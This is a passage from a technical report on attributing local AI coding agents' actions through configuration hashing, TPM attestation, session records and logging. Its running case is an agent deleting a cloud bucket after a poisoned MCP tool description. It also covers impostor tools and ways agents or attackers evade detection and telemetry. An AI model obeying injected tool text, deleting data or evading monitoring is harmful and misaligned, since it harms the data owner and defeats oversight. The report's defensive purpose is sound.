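9 hashes × 32 bytes = 288 bytes
```

*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) uses such a tree for messages between agents. It puts the byte 0x00 before the data in each leaf and 0x01 before the data in every higher node, so nobody can present a higher node as a leaf. For a configuration, each leaf should also contain a random value. Otherwise an outsider could guess the contents of a neighbouring leaf, such as "permission mode: ask", and check the guess against the leaf's hash.

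The 288 bytes prove that an item is in the tree, but not that another item is absent. A company can prove that its approved MCP server was part of the configuration even if an unapproved one was too. To rule out an unapproved server, a verifier needs either the whole list or a tree with its leaves in alphabetical order, where two adjacent leaves prove that nothing is between them. The verifier must then trust the measuring program to have sorted the leaves and included every item.

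### Deciding which configurations to approve

The simplest check compares the root hash with a list of approved hashes. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) uses a similar comparison to detect "definition drift", which happens when someone gives an approved agent a different model, a new tool or a weaker prompt without another review. This kind of check works well for one agent on a server that rarely changes.

On laptops, the list of acceptable root hashes soon becomes unmanageable. Suppose employees may use five optional plugins, each in one of three approved versions. Each plugin then has four possible states, including absent, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 acceptable combinations, each with its own root hash. A sixth plugin raises the number to 4,096, and having three releases of the harness in use at once raises it to 12,288.

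Writing a rule for each item avoids this, because the company can then approve the 18 plugin versions and three harness releases separately. The laptop sends the full list of items with a signed root hash. The verifier recomputes the root hash from the list, much as it replays a boot log to check a TPM quote, and then applies a rule to each item. It must also reject any item that no rule covers.

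A rule can also name a publisher instead of an exact hash. Bernstein's software, for instance, accepts an MCP server if its manifest has a valid signature from a publisher on the company's list. The signature covers the server's code only if the manifest includes a hash of the server's files, which is optional. When a company first adds the check to an existing installation, the software by default logs a warning if a server fails the check and loads it anyway.

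In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026), an agent's certificate contains a hash of a manifest that lists each approved tool's name, version, code hash and permissions. A verifier grants access only if the hash of the current tools matches, so adding or changing one tool makes the certificate unusable until someone approves the new set. Text that the agent reads while it works does not affect the hash.

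The checks take little time. On an Apple M2 laptop processor, hashing a manifest took 5.1 microseconds for 10 tools and 51.6 microseconds for 100, and verifying a chain of certificates took about 97 microseconds. A more private version lets an agent prove facts about its certificate to another company without revealing the tools. Verification in this version took 13.8 milliseconds. In a test with five agents that made real calls to a language model, all the checks and logging together added about 10 milliseconds to a one-minute run.

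The test detected all seven staged attacks, with no false alarms in 90 normal runs. This is weaker evidence of security than it may appear, because Zhou chose attacks that the framework was designed to catch. The comparison also depends on an honest report of the current tools. In the private version, the agent computes the hash itself, so an altered agent could submit the old manifest. Zhou also built a small, separate proxy that sits between the agent and its tools and can check the calls that pass through it.

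Ten tools that update weekly need about 520 new certificates a year. Issuing them takes very little computation, but a person who has to approve ten updates a week may stop reading them. Zhou suggests rules such as `web_search@^2.0`, which accepts any release of version 2. The certificate then no longer identifies the exact code, so the session record should include the hash of the release that ran.

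### Can safe parts add up to an unsafe agent?

*Who Governs the Machine?*, which sets out a Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy (MIGT), considers checking skills with hardware attestation at launch. The harness would load a fixed set of skills and tools, and the hardware would measure them together with the agent's program and model. One signed report could then show a service that the agent had only these tools. The paper calls the idea speculative, and nobody has deployed it. The tools must stay the same throughout the session and the agent must run in isolated hardware, so the approach suits a confidential virtual machine better than a laptop.

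Even a perfect report would not solve what the paper calls the composition problem. An approved skill that reads customer files and another that sends email may each be reasonable alone, but an agent with both can send customer files to a stranger. The paper suggests scoring the risk of the combination as well as attesting the parts. A company could also write rules about pairs, such as refusing any session that has access to both customer data and outside email.

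Shell access makes this much harder for coding agents. The agent in the bucket case didn't need a deletion tool because it could run the cloud provider's command-line program. Zhou acknowledges that a manifest can record shell access but can't be used to predict which code the agent will run with it. The credentials such an agent could read and the network it could reach may be more informative than its list of tools.

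### What the laptop cannot measure

The model is usually the most important part of the configuration that the company cannot hash. The harness sends a model name to the provider, and the weights stay on the provider's servers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) suggests recording a hash of the weights if they are public. For closed models, it suggests recording a certificate from the provider that ties the name to a particular version of the service, which means the company has to trust the provider.

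Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, offer a way to prove that an answer came from the provider. Their Agent Identity Document lists the model and tools, along with the method for checking the output of each. The hash of the whole document is the agent's identity. For a hosted model, the method can be a Web Proof:

1. The agent's computer opens an encrypted connection to the provider jointly with a notary, an independent service. Neither can complete the connection alone.
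2. Only the agent's computer can read the messages, but the notary signs a commitment to them.
3. The agent's computer can later reveal parts of the exchange, such as the model name and the answer, and keep the access key hidden.

The calls typically took less than three times as long as direct ones. The method is meant for cases where the computer's owner may be dishonest, so it could stop an employee from inventing a model's answer to blame the agent. But Grigor and colleagues assume that outside services behave as specified, so the proofs will still be valid if the provider quietly serves a different model under the same name.

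Repeating old prompts can sometimes reveal such a change. Zhou sent 100 prompts ten times each to nine models from seven providers, using settings meant to make the answers repeatable. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the average match between a model's own answers was 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Different models matched each other at 0.114 on average. The method is therefore promising for models whose answers to a repeated prompt barely vary, but of little use for others.

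Passing the test is also inconclusive. If a substitute model fails on a fraction *p* of prompts, it passes *n* independent checks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 50 passes, the company can be 99% confident only that *p* is below about 9% for prompts like those in the test. A model that misbehaves only after one rare phrase could easily pass.

Companies that run an open-weight model themselves can measure the model along with the agent's code and policy. A system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) does this inside protected cloud hardware. It reuses earlier measurements of unchanged parts, so it only has to measure the additions for each new report.

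A remote MCP server poses the same problem as a hosted model, because the laptop can hash the tool descriptions it receives but not the code that runs the tools. Even if the company knows a tool's version, it may not know how the tool behaves. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to give different responses although their versions had not changed, three of them after a reinstall. Zhou's manifest would probably miss such changes in closed-source tools, because it hashes only their name, version and public interface.

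*ProbeID* identifies a tool by its behaviour. When the company approves a tool, it stores the tool's responses to a set of test inputs, and it later repeats a secret selection of those inputs. In one experiment, eight impostor tools had the same description as the right tool but behaved differently. ProbeID chose the right tool in 95.6% of cases, whereas choosing by description was about as accurate as guessing among the nine tools. Simply checking whether the responses were identical worked equally well.

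In a test with a working agent, the check reduced the number of tasks with corrupted results from 15 of 16 to 9. It always missed two altered tools, because none of the stored inputs triggered their new behaviour. It would also miss a tool that gave the right answers while copying data to a stranger. A company can safely test `find_unused` this way, but it would need a separate test account to check a tool that deletes things.

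The text that an agent reads during a session has no reference value, because nobody knows in advance which web pages, files and tool results it will contain. Zhou therefore treats this text separately from the tools. The tools determine which actions the agent can take, and the text influences which of them it chooses. However, the model receives both as text, which is why prompt injection can work. The company can hash what the agent read and keep the hashes with the record of its actions, but it cannot approve the text beforehand.

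### Changes during the session

A measurement taken at launch can be out of date within minutes. Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits to the running session, including changes to permissions. It reads a few values only at launch, so editing one of them changes the file but not the running session.

Using the toy hash again, the overnight session might have gone like this:

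| Time | Event | Root hash |
|---|---|---|
| 17:30 | The employee starts the agent, which must ask before using cloud storage commands | 96 |
| 17:52 | The employee approves one such command and chooses "don't ask again" | 59 |
| 23:10 | The MCP server sends the new description of `find_unused` | 25 |
| 02:14 | The agent deletes the bucket | 25 |

If the company had measured only at launch, its record would describe an agent that had to ask before deleting anything. The investigator might then conclude that the employee had approved the deletion at 02:14, or that someone had bypassed the harness. To avoid this, the company should measure again and keep the earlier results, with their times, whenever:

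- a settings, instruction or skill file changes or loads;
- the user switches the model, the permission mode or the working directory;
- an MCP server connects again or changes its tools;
- the agent is about to do something risky, such as deleting data.

Claude Code can trigger some of these measurements through hooks, which are commands that it runs when certain events occur. The `ConfigChange` event occurs when a settings or skill file changes during a session, and a hook can log or block the change. The `InstructionsLoaded` event occurs when an instruction file enters the model's input, which can happen well after the session starts, according to Anthropic's documentation. But `ConfigChange` does not occur when new managed settings arrive from the company's device management system. A user can also switch models for one session without saving the choice as a default, so watching files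 alone would miss some changes. Because hooks are themselves settings, the company should define them in the managed settings, which have the highest priority.

As with program files, the most reliable method is to measure each new configuration value at the moment of use. Measuring on a timer is a useful addition but a poor substitute. If the company measures every ten minutes, someone can loosen a permission, let the agent act and restore the old value between measurements. Even a measurement just before the deletion leaves a short gap in which the configuration could change.

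Several proposals leave part of this measurement to others or to later work. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved versions just before the model runs. The paper tests this only in a simulation, where the check took place once, when a request first arrived from another organisation. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) checks an MCP server when it connects and relies on a separate monitor to detect later changes. The monitor compares each tool with the version it first saw after admission, so it cannot detect a tool description that was bad from the start.

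### Should a measurement cover everything?

Some designers think a measurement should leave most of this out. *Remote Attestation Protocol*, the documentation of a small project, recommends measuring the code that handles keys, the rules about tools and the build provenance. It excludes the model's weights as "too dynamic" and prompts because they change often. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) similarly bases an agent's long-term identity on properties that rarely change, such as its version, but it includes the hash of the agent's model among them.

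The argument for a small core is mainly practical. If the root hash changes twenty times a day, nobody will review every change, and a service that requires an approved root will constantly refuse legitimate agents. An identity is also supposed to last. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) excludes what an agent learns from experience from its identity hash. An auditor can then recognise the agent after it learns something new, although its behaviour may have changed.

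Another option is to check behaviour instead of hashes. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) recounts years of research on attesting higher-level properties of programs. Its own system, AEGIS, attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits that follow from its authorised job. This could catch a harmful action by an agent with a fully approved configuration, but only if one of the limits covers that action. The result also wouldn't show which setting or description led to the action.

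For attribution, a company can keep both a core hash and a full root hash. It can use the core hash to decide whether an agent gets access, and review the core again only when something in it changes. It can use the full root hash, with the list of items it covers, for investigations. In the overnight session, a core hash that covered permissions but not prompts would have changed at 17:52, when the agent no longer had to ask. It would probably have stayed the same at 23:10, when the model received a new description of the buckets as safe to delete.

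## How are the five facts joined into one session identity?

Five facts can each be correct and still describe a session that never took place. Suppose an attacker runs an altered agent on their own computer and wants the company's authorisation server to give it a token for cloud storage. The server asks for evidence of all five facts. The attacker has malware on the employee's laptop and on a colleague's, and sends this:

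| Fact | Evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OS user | UID 1000 | The employee's laptop at 17:30 |
| Enterprise identity | The employee's ID token | The employee's sign-in at 09:00 |
| Device | A TPM quote with approved startup measurements | The colleague's laptop, a moment ago |
| Program | The hash and signature of an approved release | The publisher's download site |
| Active configuration | Root hash 96, under which the agent must ask before using cloud storage commands | The employee's laptop at 17:30 |

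Every line is true and every signature is valid. Together, the lines describe the employee running an approved agent on a healthy laptop with its safeguards on, but the token would go to the attacker's computer. This is the splicing problem. A company can also cause it by accident if it uses the employee's name to join logs from different times.

Okutomi (2026), in *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses the broader term "context diversion" for any case where a verifier accepts valid evidence for a service, agent, task or target other than the intended one.

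### How to prevent splicing

The server can start by sending a nonce and rejecting any statement that doesn't include it, which rules out the old ID token and the 17:30 measurements. The publisher's signature on the program can't contain a nonce, so something on the laptop has to measure the installed copy and put the nonce in its own statement.

The colleague's laptop still passes, because the malware on it can request a new quote with the right nonce. This is a relay attack, and it affects cloud hardware too. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), protocols that put only a nonce in the hardware's report are weak against one form of this attack. Stronger protocols also include data specific to the connection, such as the server's certificate. *PRA-TLS* (2026) instead checks that two programs in protected hardware are on the same machine. Each program derives a secret key from the machine it runs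 on, then one encrypts the nonce and the other tries to decrypt it. If an attacker has relayed the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails.

A laptop can get a similar guarantee by signing all five facts together with one device key:

```
record hash = H(nonce || session ID || OS user || enterprise identity
                || device key || program || configuration)
```

The laptop requests a quote from its TPM, with this hash in place of the plain nonce. The quote ties the startup measurements to the record. At enrolment, the company confirmed that the attestation key and the device key were in the same TPM, so it can reject a record that arrives with the colleague's quote.

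One laptop may run several sessions at once, all with the same device key. If one session must ask before using cloud storage commands and another doesn't have to, malware could combine the first session's configuration with the second session's process. To keep the sessions apart, the measuring program gives each one a random ID and attaches it to every measurement of that session.

Even an accurate record goes out of date, as the 17:30 record did when the employee chose "don't ask again". Each record therefore needs a short lifetime, such as ten minutes, and the laptop should produce a new one sooner if it detects a change.

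The last weakness is that someone could steal the token the server issues after checking the record. To make a stolen copy useless, the server can put a hash of the device's public key in the token, and the storage service can require a signature from the matching private key with each request. DPoP is an OAuth standard for such signatures. As before, this doesn't stop malware on the laptop that can request signatures.

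### A complete session record

With these protections, a record for the bucket case might look like the one below. The collector, a separate program on the laptop, gathered the facts at 02:10, when the session renewed its token.

```json
{
  "session_id": "coding-agent-7f3a",
  "nonce": "b7e2...",
  "session_started": "2026-12-04T17:30Z",
  "issued": "2026-12-05T02:10Z",
  "expires": "2026-12-05T02:20Z",
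  "os_user": { "uid": 1000, "login_uid": 1000 },
  "enterprise_identity": {
    "issuer": "signin.example.com",
    "subject": "employee@example.com",
    "authenticated": "2026-12-04T09:00Z"
  },
  "device": { "key": "5d20...", "serial": "LT-0417" },
  "program": {
    "publisher": "Example Ltd",
    "sha256": "e318...",
    "started_by": ["terminal", "shell"]
  },
  "configuration": {
    "root_hash": "25",
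    "root_hash_at_launch": "96",
    "model": "C"
  }
}
```

The laptop sends the ID token, the TPM quote and the device key's signature alongside the record. The quote and the signature can't be inside the record because both depend on its hash. The root hashes are the toy values from the overnight session.

| Field | Source | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| `nonce` | The authorisation server | The server compares it with the one it sent |
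| `session_id` | The collector, at launch | The collector's own report |
| `session_started` | The kernel's process records | The operating system |
| `issued`, `expires` | The laptop's clock | The operating system, and the server can compare its own clock |
| `os_user` | The kernel | The operating system |
| `enterprise_identity` | The ID token | The identity provider's signature |
| `device.key` | The TPM | Hardware |
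| `device.serial` | Enrolment | The company's inventory, or Apple's certificate for a Mac |
| Startup measurements in the quote | The TPM | Hardware, but only for the state at startup |
| `program.publisher` | The program's code signature | The operating system's signature check |
| `program.sha256` | The collector's measurement of the opened file | The operating system and the collector |
| `program.started_by` | Process events | The operating system |
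| Both root hashes | Files that the collector reads, and values that the harness exports | The operating system for the files, the agent's own report for the rest |
| `configuration.model` | The harness | The agent's own report |

Hardware proves only the device key and the startup measurements. The device key's signature also covers every other field but doesn't make those fields more reliable. If the harness reports model C while using another model, the TPM will still sign the false value.

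If the deletion request contains this session ID, an investigator can look up the record, which shows that an agent was running, that the employee had last authenticated about 17 hours earlier, and that the configuration had changed since launch.

### Four designs

Recent designs for laptops join some of these facts, each with a different program in the collector's role. In July 2026, Culea proposed a local trust anchor for 1Password, a separate signed application that gives credentials to agents:

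1. At installation, the anchor creates a device key in the laptop's security hardware and enrols its public half with the authorisation server. If device management vouches for the laptop, the server trusts the anchor more than if only the user's sign-in does.
2. The employee signs in with a phishing-resistant method, such as a passkey.
3. The agent asks the anchor for a credential, and the anchor checks the agent's code signature through the operating system.
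4. If the signature is acceptable, the anchor issues an identity token that lasts ten minutes or less. It contains the agent's publisher, taken from the code signature, so the agent can't choose its own.
5. The server checks this token with the employee's and issues a delegated token with both names, as in the `sub` and `act` example.

The server relies on the anchor and never examines the agent itself. The anchor relies on the operating system's signature check, which has the weakness with interpreters described earlier. The design doesn't measure the configuration.

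An access token stolen from the agent's memory works for about 15 minutes, and local agents get no refresh tokens. An overnight session would therefore probably have lost access long before 02:14.

Culea calls the architecture aspirational. 1Password's integration with Claude already checks the requesting application's signature, asks the person to approve each request and logs what it releases, but it doesn't yet issue tokens with both names. Some components are in use elsewhere. According to *AI Identity*, the company Block runs SPIFFE, the standard behind the anchor's identity tokens, together with OAuth in production.

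The design in *Agent Authenticator*, from November 2026, puts a background program called the authenticator outside the agent's account or sandbox. It works like this:

1. A service sends a nonce. The authenticator creates a key for that service alone and returns an attestation that includes the nonce.
2. The authenticator shows the employee a draft mandate, which lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. The employee signs it with a passkey.
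3. When the agent later contacts the service, the harness takes the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't choose which address goes into the signature.
4. The authenticator checks the mandate, then signs the address, the service's new challenge, the mandate's hash, the assurance level, the requested action and a counter.
5. The service checks all of these and issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key.

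If the counter does not increase, the service treats the credential as cloned and revokes it. One signature joins most of the evidence, which makes splicing difficult. But on a laptop the authenticator recognises the agent mainly by its process ancestry, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat that check. The mandate limits what the agent may do but does not record the agent's settings. The design has no full implementation, and its security analysis is informal.

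*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026), published on 1 December, presents a demonstration with Amazon Web Services (AWS). The demonstration relies on App Attest, which lets a server verify that a request came from an unmodified copy of a particular application. Apple brought App Attest to the Mac with macOS 27.

1. The AWS command-line program needs credentials and starts Steele's helper application to get them.
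2. The helper looks for signs of an agent in the environment variables it has inherited. Claude Code sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`, for example, and Codex sets `CODEX_THREAD_ID`.
3. The helper connects to Steele's identity provider with a key in the Mac's Secure Enclave, which no other application can use.
4. The provider issues a token that includes the person, the agent, the agent's session and the laptop's serial number.
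5. AWS exchanges the token for temporary credentials and copies these details into CloudTrail, its activity log.

The example event contains these fields:

| CloudTrail field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | `aidan` | The person |
| `agent` | `amp` | The coding agent Amp |
| `agent_session` | An identifier that starts with `T-01a23088` | The agent's own identifier for the conversation |
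| `device_serial` | `J67WRH06T2` | The laptop |
| `agent_evidence` | `env` | The helper recognised the agent from an environment variable |

This design comes closest of the four to solving the bucket case with an ordinary cloud log, and Steele gives a missing storage bucket as an example of its use. The last field is a good idea because it shows how weak the evidence for the agent is. The event doesn't cover the agent's code or configuration, since App Attest applies to the helper.

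The demonstration is far from a finished product. An AI system wrote all the code, and Steele hasn't reviewed it closely. In *AppAttest for MacOS27*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer explains that only the main application can use App Attest on a Mac, so a company can't put the check in an app extension. AWS warns in documentation for an earlier form of the feature that some of its services don't log the person an action was for, so a company should test this for each service it cares about.

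Ceros, a commercial product, covers the most facts. The employee starts the agent through a wrapper by running `ceros claude` instead of `claude`. The record in Beyond Identity's example includes the verified person, the user's UID, whether disk encryption and Secure Boot are on, and the chain of programs, with the start time, account and signature of each. Ceros sends the signed record with each of the agent's requests.

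The collection time of under 250 milliseconds is the vendor's own figure. An employee who types plain `claude` would bypass the wrapper, so the company needs a way to notice or block sessions that have no record.

| | Local trust anchor | *Agent Authenticator* | Steele | Ceros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS user | Not in the token | Not in the signed data | Not in the log | UID and effective UID |
| Enterprise identity | From the employee's sign-in | The person whose passkey signed the mandate | From the identity provider | A verified identity linked to the UID |
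| Device | Enrolled device key | Attested key and assurance level | Key in the Secure Enclave, serial number | Security state, hardware-bound signing key |
| Program | Code signature | Process ancestry, and code signature where available | Environment variable | Signatures and process ancestry |
| Configuration | No | No, but the mandate sets limits | No | At launch |
| Status in December 2026 | Partly built | Design | Demonstration | Product |

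*InterSAGE* (2026) also proposes putting several facts in one credential, an Agent Identity Card that binds the developer's signing key, a hash of the code, the operator's sign-in and the context the agent works in. To forge a card, an attacker would have to get all four right at once. But the card doesn't identify the laptop, and it describes an agent that persists over time, so two sessions of the same agent could have identical cards.

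### Did the person or the agent make the request?

Each of these designs needs a way to recognise an agent when a request arrives. Environment variables are convenient because the agent's tools inherit them, but Steele calls this detection best-effort and acknowledges that a malicious agent could start a tool with a clean environment. Detection can also fail by accident. For example, `sudo` normally removes most variables before it runs a command, so an agent's request might look like the employee's.

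Conversely, an employee who wants to delete a bucket and blame the agent can set `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID` by hand before typing the command. App Attest doesn't help in either case, because the helper is genuine and reports the variable accurately, even though the variable's value is misleading.

Process ancestry is harder to fake. NoxKey's *How We Built Process-Tree Agent Detection* describes using it as a fallback when a program requests a password or key. Requests through NoxKey's MCP server already identify the agent, but a plain shell command doesn't, so NoxKey looks for an agent among the command's ancestors. A program can escape detection by detaching from its parent. A company could record both kinds of evidence and investigate when they disagree.

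An agent could also use a credential that the employee obtained and the laptop saved. Steele's helper encrypts saved credentials with a key in the Secure Enclave and ties the encryption to the detection result, so a credential saved for the person won't decrypt when the helper detects an agent.

With all of these methods, an undetected agent looks like a person. Steele suggests that a company could let people read certain files and deny the same requests from agents, but that rule would stop only the agents the helper recognises. For risky actions, it is safer to assume an agent is acting unless a person proves they are present, for instance with a fingerprint.

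The proof has to cover the exact action, because a fingerprint scan that unlocks a credential for an hour would also cover whatever else the agent does in that hour. In *Agent Authenticator*, the signed data has one flag for an action within the mandate and another for an action that a person approved individually. For individual approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's device, possibly a phone, and the person's passkey signs a hash of the request, so nobody can reuse the approval for another action.

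The person must also see what they are approving on a screen that the agent can't control. *I-HITL* (2026) criticises a package from World, which offers proofs that a user is human, because World's app displays a description that the agent wrote and the proof isn't tied to that description. The agent could show "delete temporary files" while requesting the deletion of the bucket. With a trustworthy display and an approval tied to the request, the overnight agent would have had to wait until the employee looked at their phone.

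### What should the service check?

The splicing problem can return if the storage service checks each piece of evidence separately. Okutomi's proposal addresses the service's side of the exchange. Okutomi submitted it to the IETF as an individual, not through a working group, and published the sixth revision in July 2026. The proposal's central rule is that a service must not accept an agent unless the grant of authority, the proof of the agent's key, the connection, the freshness checks, any required attestation and the service's own policy all describe the same interaction.

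The service must take the expected values from its own policy. If an agent's request includes the label "test environment", the service may compare the label with the value it expects, but it must not apply the rules for test environments just because the label is there.

To tie the evidence to one connection, the proposal uses a feature of TLS, the standard for encrypted connections:

1. An authority that the service trusts signs a grant, which states what the agent may do and identifies the agent's key.
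2. The agent and the service each derive a secret value from their shared connection. The calculation includes a hash of the grant, the intended service, the task, the target and the service's nonce.
3. The agent signs a hash of this value with its key.
4. The service compares the hash with its own. If an attacker relays messages between two connections, the values don't match.

Research on FIDO UAF, a standard for signing in without a password, shows why this check can't be optional. *Cryptographic Binding Should Not Be Optional* (2025) used formal methods to analyse the standard and found that it didn't require the check, a server could accept a proof made for the wrong connection, and the proof identified only the two endpoints, not the TLS session between them. An attack that exploited these faults let an adversary pose as a legitimate client to eBay's open-source UAF server. The proposal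 directly addresses the last fault, which matters because an endpoint's key stays the same from one connection to the next.

Okutomi separates acceptance into eight checks, from the live connection to the agent's permissions. One check distinguishes agents on the same machine, which is useful on a laptop, but none specifically covers configuration. Attestation is optional unless the service's policy requires it. The service must also reject an old proof on a new connection, so a laptop that loses its network overnight has to prove its identity again when it reconnects.

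Many companies send their traffic through a gateway that decrypts it, so the service's connection is with the gateway rather than the agent. The proposal requires extra rules for this arrangement but doesn't fully define them. It also leaves details such as the token format to other documents, so following the proposal isn't enough to make two products work together. An accepted agent may still fail at the task or do something harmful, and Okutomi requires the service's result to state that acceptance doesn't prove an action was correct or even took place.

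### How much depends on the collector?

A corrupted collector can report an approved harness while an altered one is running, and the device key will sign the report. The company can have the collector itself measured, but the order of measurements matters. Rowe (2016), in *Principles of Layered Attestation*, explains this with a virus scanner. If the system checks the scanner after the scan, an attacker can corrupt the scanner days earlier, use it to hide malware, and restore it just before the check. If the check comes first, the attacker has to corrupt the scanner in the short time between the check and the scan.

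Rowe proves more generally that if a system measures its deeper components first, an attacker can corrupt a component undetected only by recently corrupting something it depends on, or by corrupting something deeper still. On the employee's laptop, the order of measurement would be kernel, collector, harness and configuration.

This guarantee is weaker for a laptop than it may appear, because "recently" means since the component was last measured. The laptop measured its kernel at 08:55, so by 02:10 the next day an attacker had had over 17 hours to take it over. Anyone who controls the kernel can deceive the collector, however carefully the collector works. Regular restarts would shorten the time between measurements.

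Evidence can also change after the collector takes a measurement. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) compares this to crime scene evidence, where investigators must account for everyone who handled an item. Its algorithms find every component that could alter a measurement before the verifier sees it, and redesign the attestation to leave as few of these components as possible. For example, if the collector saves its results to a file in the employee's account and another program sends the file for signing, every program in that account could edit the results first. Having the collector hash the record and request the signature itself removes that opportunity.

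A company can take a few practical steps:

- Run the collector under a separate account, so that the agent and the employee's other programs can't change it.
- Let only the collector use the device key. A Mac can tie a key to one signed application, as in Steele's demonstration, whereas a TPM by itself can't tell which program is asking for a signature.
- Read settings and process details directly where possible, and ask the harness only for values that nothing else can supply.

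None of this fully protects against an employee with administrator rights, who could replace the collector or the software that guards its key. If the company needs records that its own developers can't falsify, it can take away those rights or run the agent in a confidential virtual machine, whose launch measurement can cover both the collector and the agent.

### Who needs to see the record?

The complete record includes the employee's identity, the laptop's serial number and some evidence of when the employee was working. Most recipients need only part of it.

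| Recipient | What it needs | What it can usually do without |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's investigators | The full record and the list of measured items | Access to everyone's records when there is no incident |
| The storage service | An account reference, a session ID, whether an agent is acting, its permissions, its assurance level and an expiry time | The serial number, the OS user, the process ancestry and the agent's instructions |
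| An outsider, such as an auditor or an affected customer | Proof of one relevant fact, such as that a network rule was in force | The rest of the record |

The employer can learn a great deal even without outside disclosure. According to Beyond Identity, the Ceros dashboard shows full conversations with agents and the complete output of their tool calls. Flanagan illustrates how revealing an agent's instructions can be with the example of someone who asks for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline would learn from its website only that somebody looked at flights. An employee who made this request through the company's agent would reveal both the medical condition and the interview to the employer.

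The main danger outside the company is that services can combine their logs. A serial number or the public half of a device key may stay the same for years. If the cloud provider, a code-hosting site and a travel site all receive the device key `5d20...`, they can tell that all three accounts were used from the same laptop. The root hash of the full configuration can be almost as revealing, because an employee's mix of plugins and personal settings may be unique even in a company of 3,000. It is better for the company's verifier to check the hash and send services only the result.

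Flanagan also notes that a service doesn't necessarily need to know who gave an agent its authority in order to establish that the agent has it. The company can therefore give each service a different pseudonym for the same employee:

```
pseudonym = HMAC(company secret, service name || employee ID)
```

HMAC is a hash that also depends on a secret key. The cloud provider and the code-hosting site get unrelated values, but the company can recompute either one to find the employee. Okutomi recommends separate identifiers for each recipient and warns that a stable hash without a random component remains linkable. This would include an ordinary hash of the employee's email address.

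*Agent Authenticator* applies the same idea to keys by creating a separate one for each service. It also reduces the hardware evidence to an assurance level before a service receives it. Thousands of laptops might share the level AL2, whereas a TPM's endorsement certificate belongs to a single chip. This protection is only partial, because a service may still recognise the laptop from its network address or from unusual details in the agent's requests.

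Direct Anonymous Attestation goes further by letting a TPM prove that it is one of a large group of genuine TPMs without revealing which one. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) reports that manufacturers have put this technology, or a related one from Intel, in billions of devices. But these schemes can't handle additional attributes. A laptop could use one to prove that it has a genuine TPM, but not that it belongs to the company or runs an approved configuration. Proving those facts anonymously would take a more general kind of anonymous credential, which *Agent Authenticator* leaves to future work.

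Attribution fails if nobody can reverse the anonymity, so some designs split the information needed to reverse it between two parties. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes one such design for a national agent-identity system in China. The Ministry of Public Security holds the link between a reference number and a person's true identity, and the State Information Center holds the link between that number and the agent's public key. Neither can identify the person behind an agent without the other. A company could do the same by giving its identity team the secret for the pseudonyms and its security team the logs.

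This separation protects well against a leak or a curious official at one of the two organisations, but less well against an authority that controls both, and both belong to the same government. The Chinese system also lets subagents inherit their parent's key pair if they share its MCP server, so anyone who recovers the person's identity from a signature would still need other evidence to find out which agent acted.

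## How is a single action tied to a session?

A session record can show that an approved agent was running on the employee's laptop at 02:14, but not that this agent deleted the bucket, because other programs were running under the same account. To connect the deletion to the session, an investigator needs a record of the deletion that can be traced to `coding-agent-7f3a`.

### Four places to record an action

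| Recorder | What it sees | What it misses | Who could alter or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness, through its telemetry | The tool call, its arguments and output, and often the prompt | Whether anything changed at the service | The employee, the agent and other programs in the employee's account |
| The operating-system kernel | Processes, command lines, opened files and network connections | The prompt, and the contents of encrypted traffic | An administrator, or malware that controls the kernel |
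| A gateway between the agent and its tools | Each tool call that passes through, and whether policy allowed it | Anything that goes around it | Whoever runs the gateway, unless protected hardware isolates it |
| The service acted upon | The request and its result | What happened on the laptop | The service's operator |

Many harnesses can export telemetry using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026) reports a test of five coding agents on one task, in which four recorded the shell command they ran and its output. These records are valuable because network monitoring shows only an encrypted connection to the model provider, whatever the agent does next.

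However, developers can easily switch telemetry off, because all five agents read their settings for it from a file or environment variable that the developer controls. An agent with telemetry off looks the same in the log as an agent nobody used, so a company should set an alert for when the records stop. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot let an administrator impose the settings, but Kovrr did not test this feature.

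Telemetry also records an attempt rather than its effect. The record from OpenAI's Codex contained the command and its full output. But the cloud provider decides whether the credential permits a deletion, and only the provider's log is direct evidence that the bucket was deleted. This point holds even though Kovrr, which sells software that combines such records, has a commercial interest in it.

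The records are also hard to compare. The share of fields with standard names ranged from 5% to 100% between agents, so a search written for one agent can silently miss another's records. The standard has no field for a person's approval, but four of the agents add their own, and Google's Gemini CLI distinguishes approval by a person from automatic approval.

### What the kernel can reveal

Every process has to ask the kernel to open a file, start a program or use the network. On a busy laptop, the difficulty is working out which of these requests belong to one agent session. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, solved this by giving each session its own container:

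1. A launcher starts a new Docker container with its own set of process IDs. No process outside the container can descend from the first process inside it.
2. Inside the container, `strace`, a program that records requests to the kernel, attaches to that first process.
3. `strace` follows every process that the first one starts, and writes to a log that belongs to this container alone.

A test of this ran three sessions at once and was repeated ten times, for 30 sessions in total. Each session's activity carried its own tag. None of the 8,240 recorded events appeared in another session's log. That is only about 275 events per session, compared with about 3,500 in the main study, but the result follows mostly from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the setup worked.

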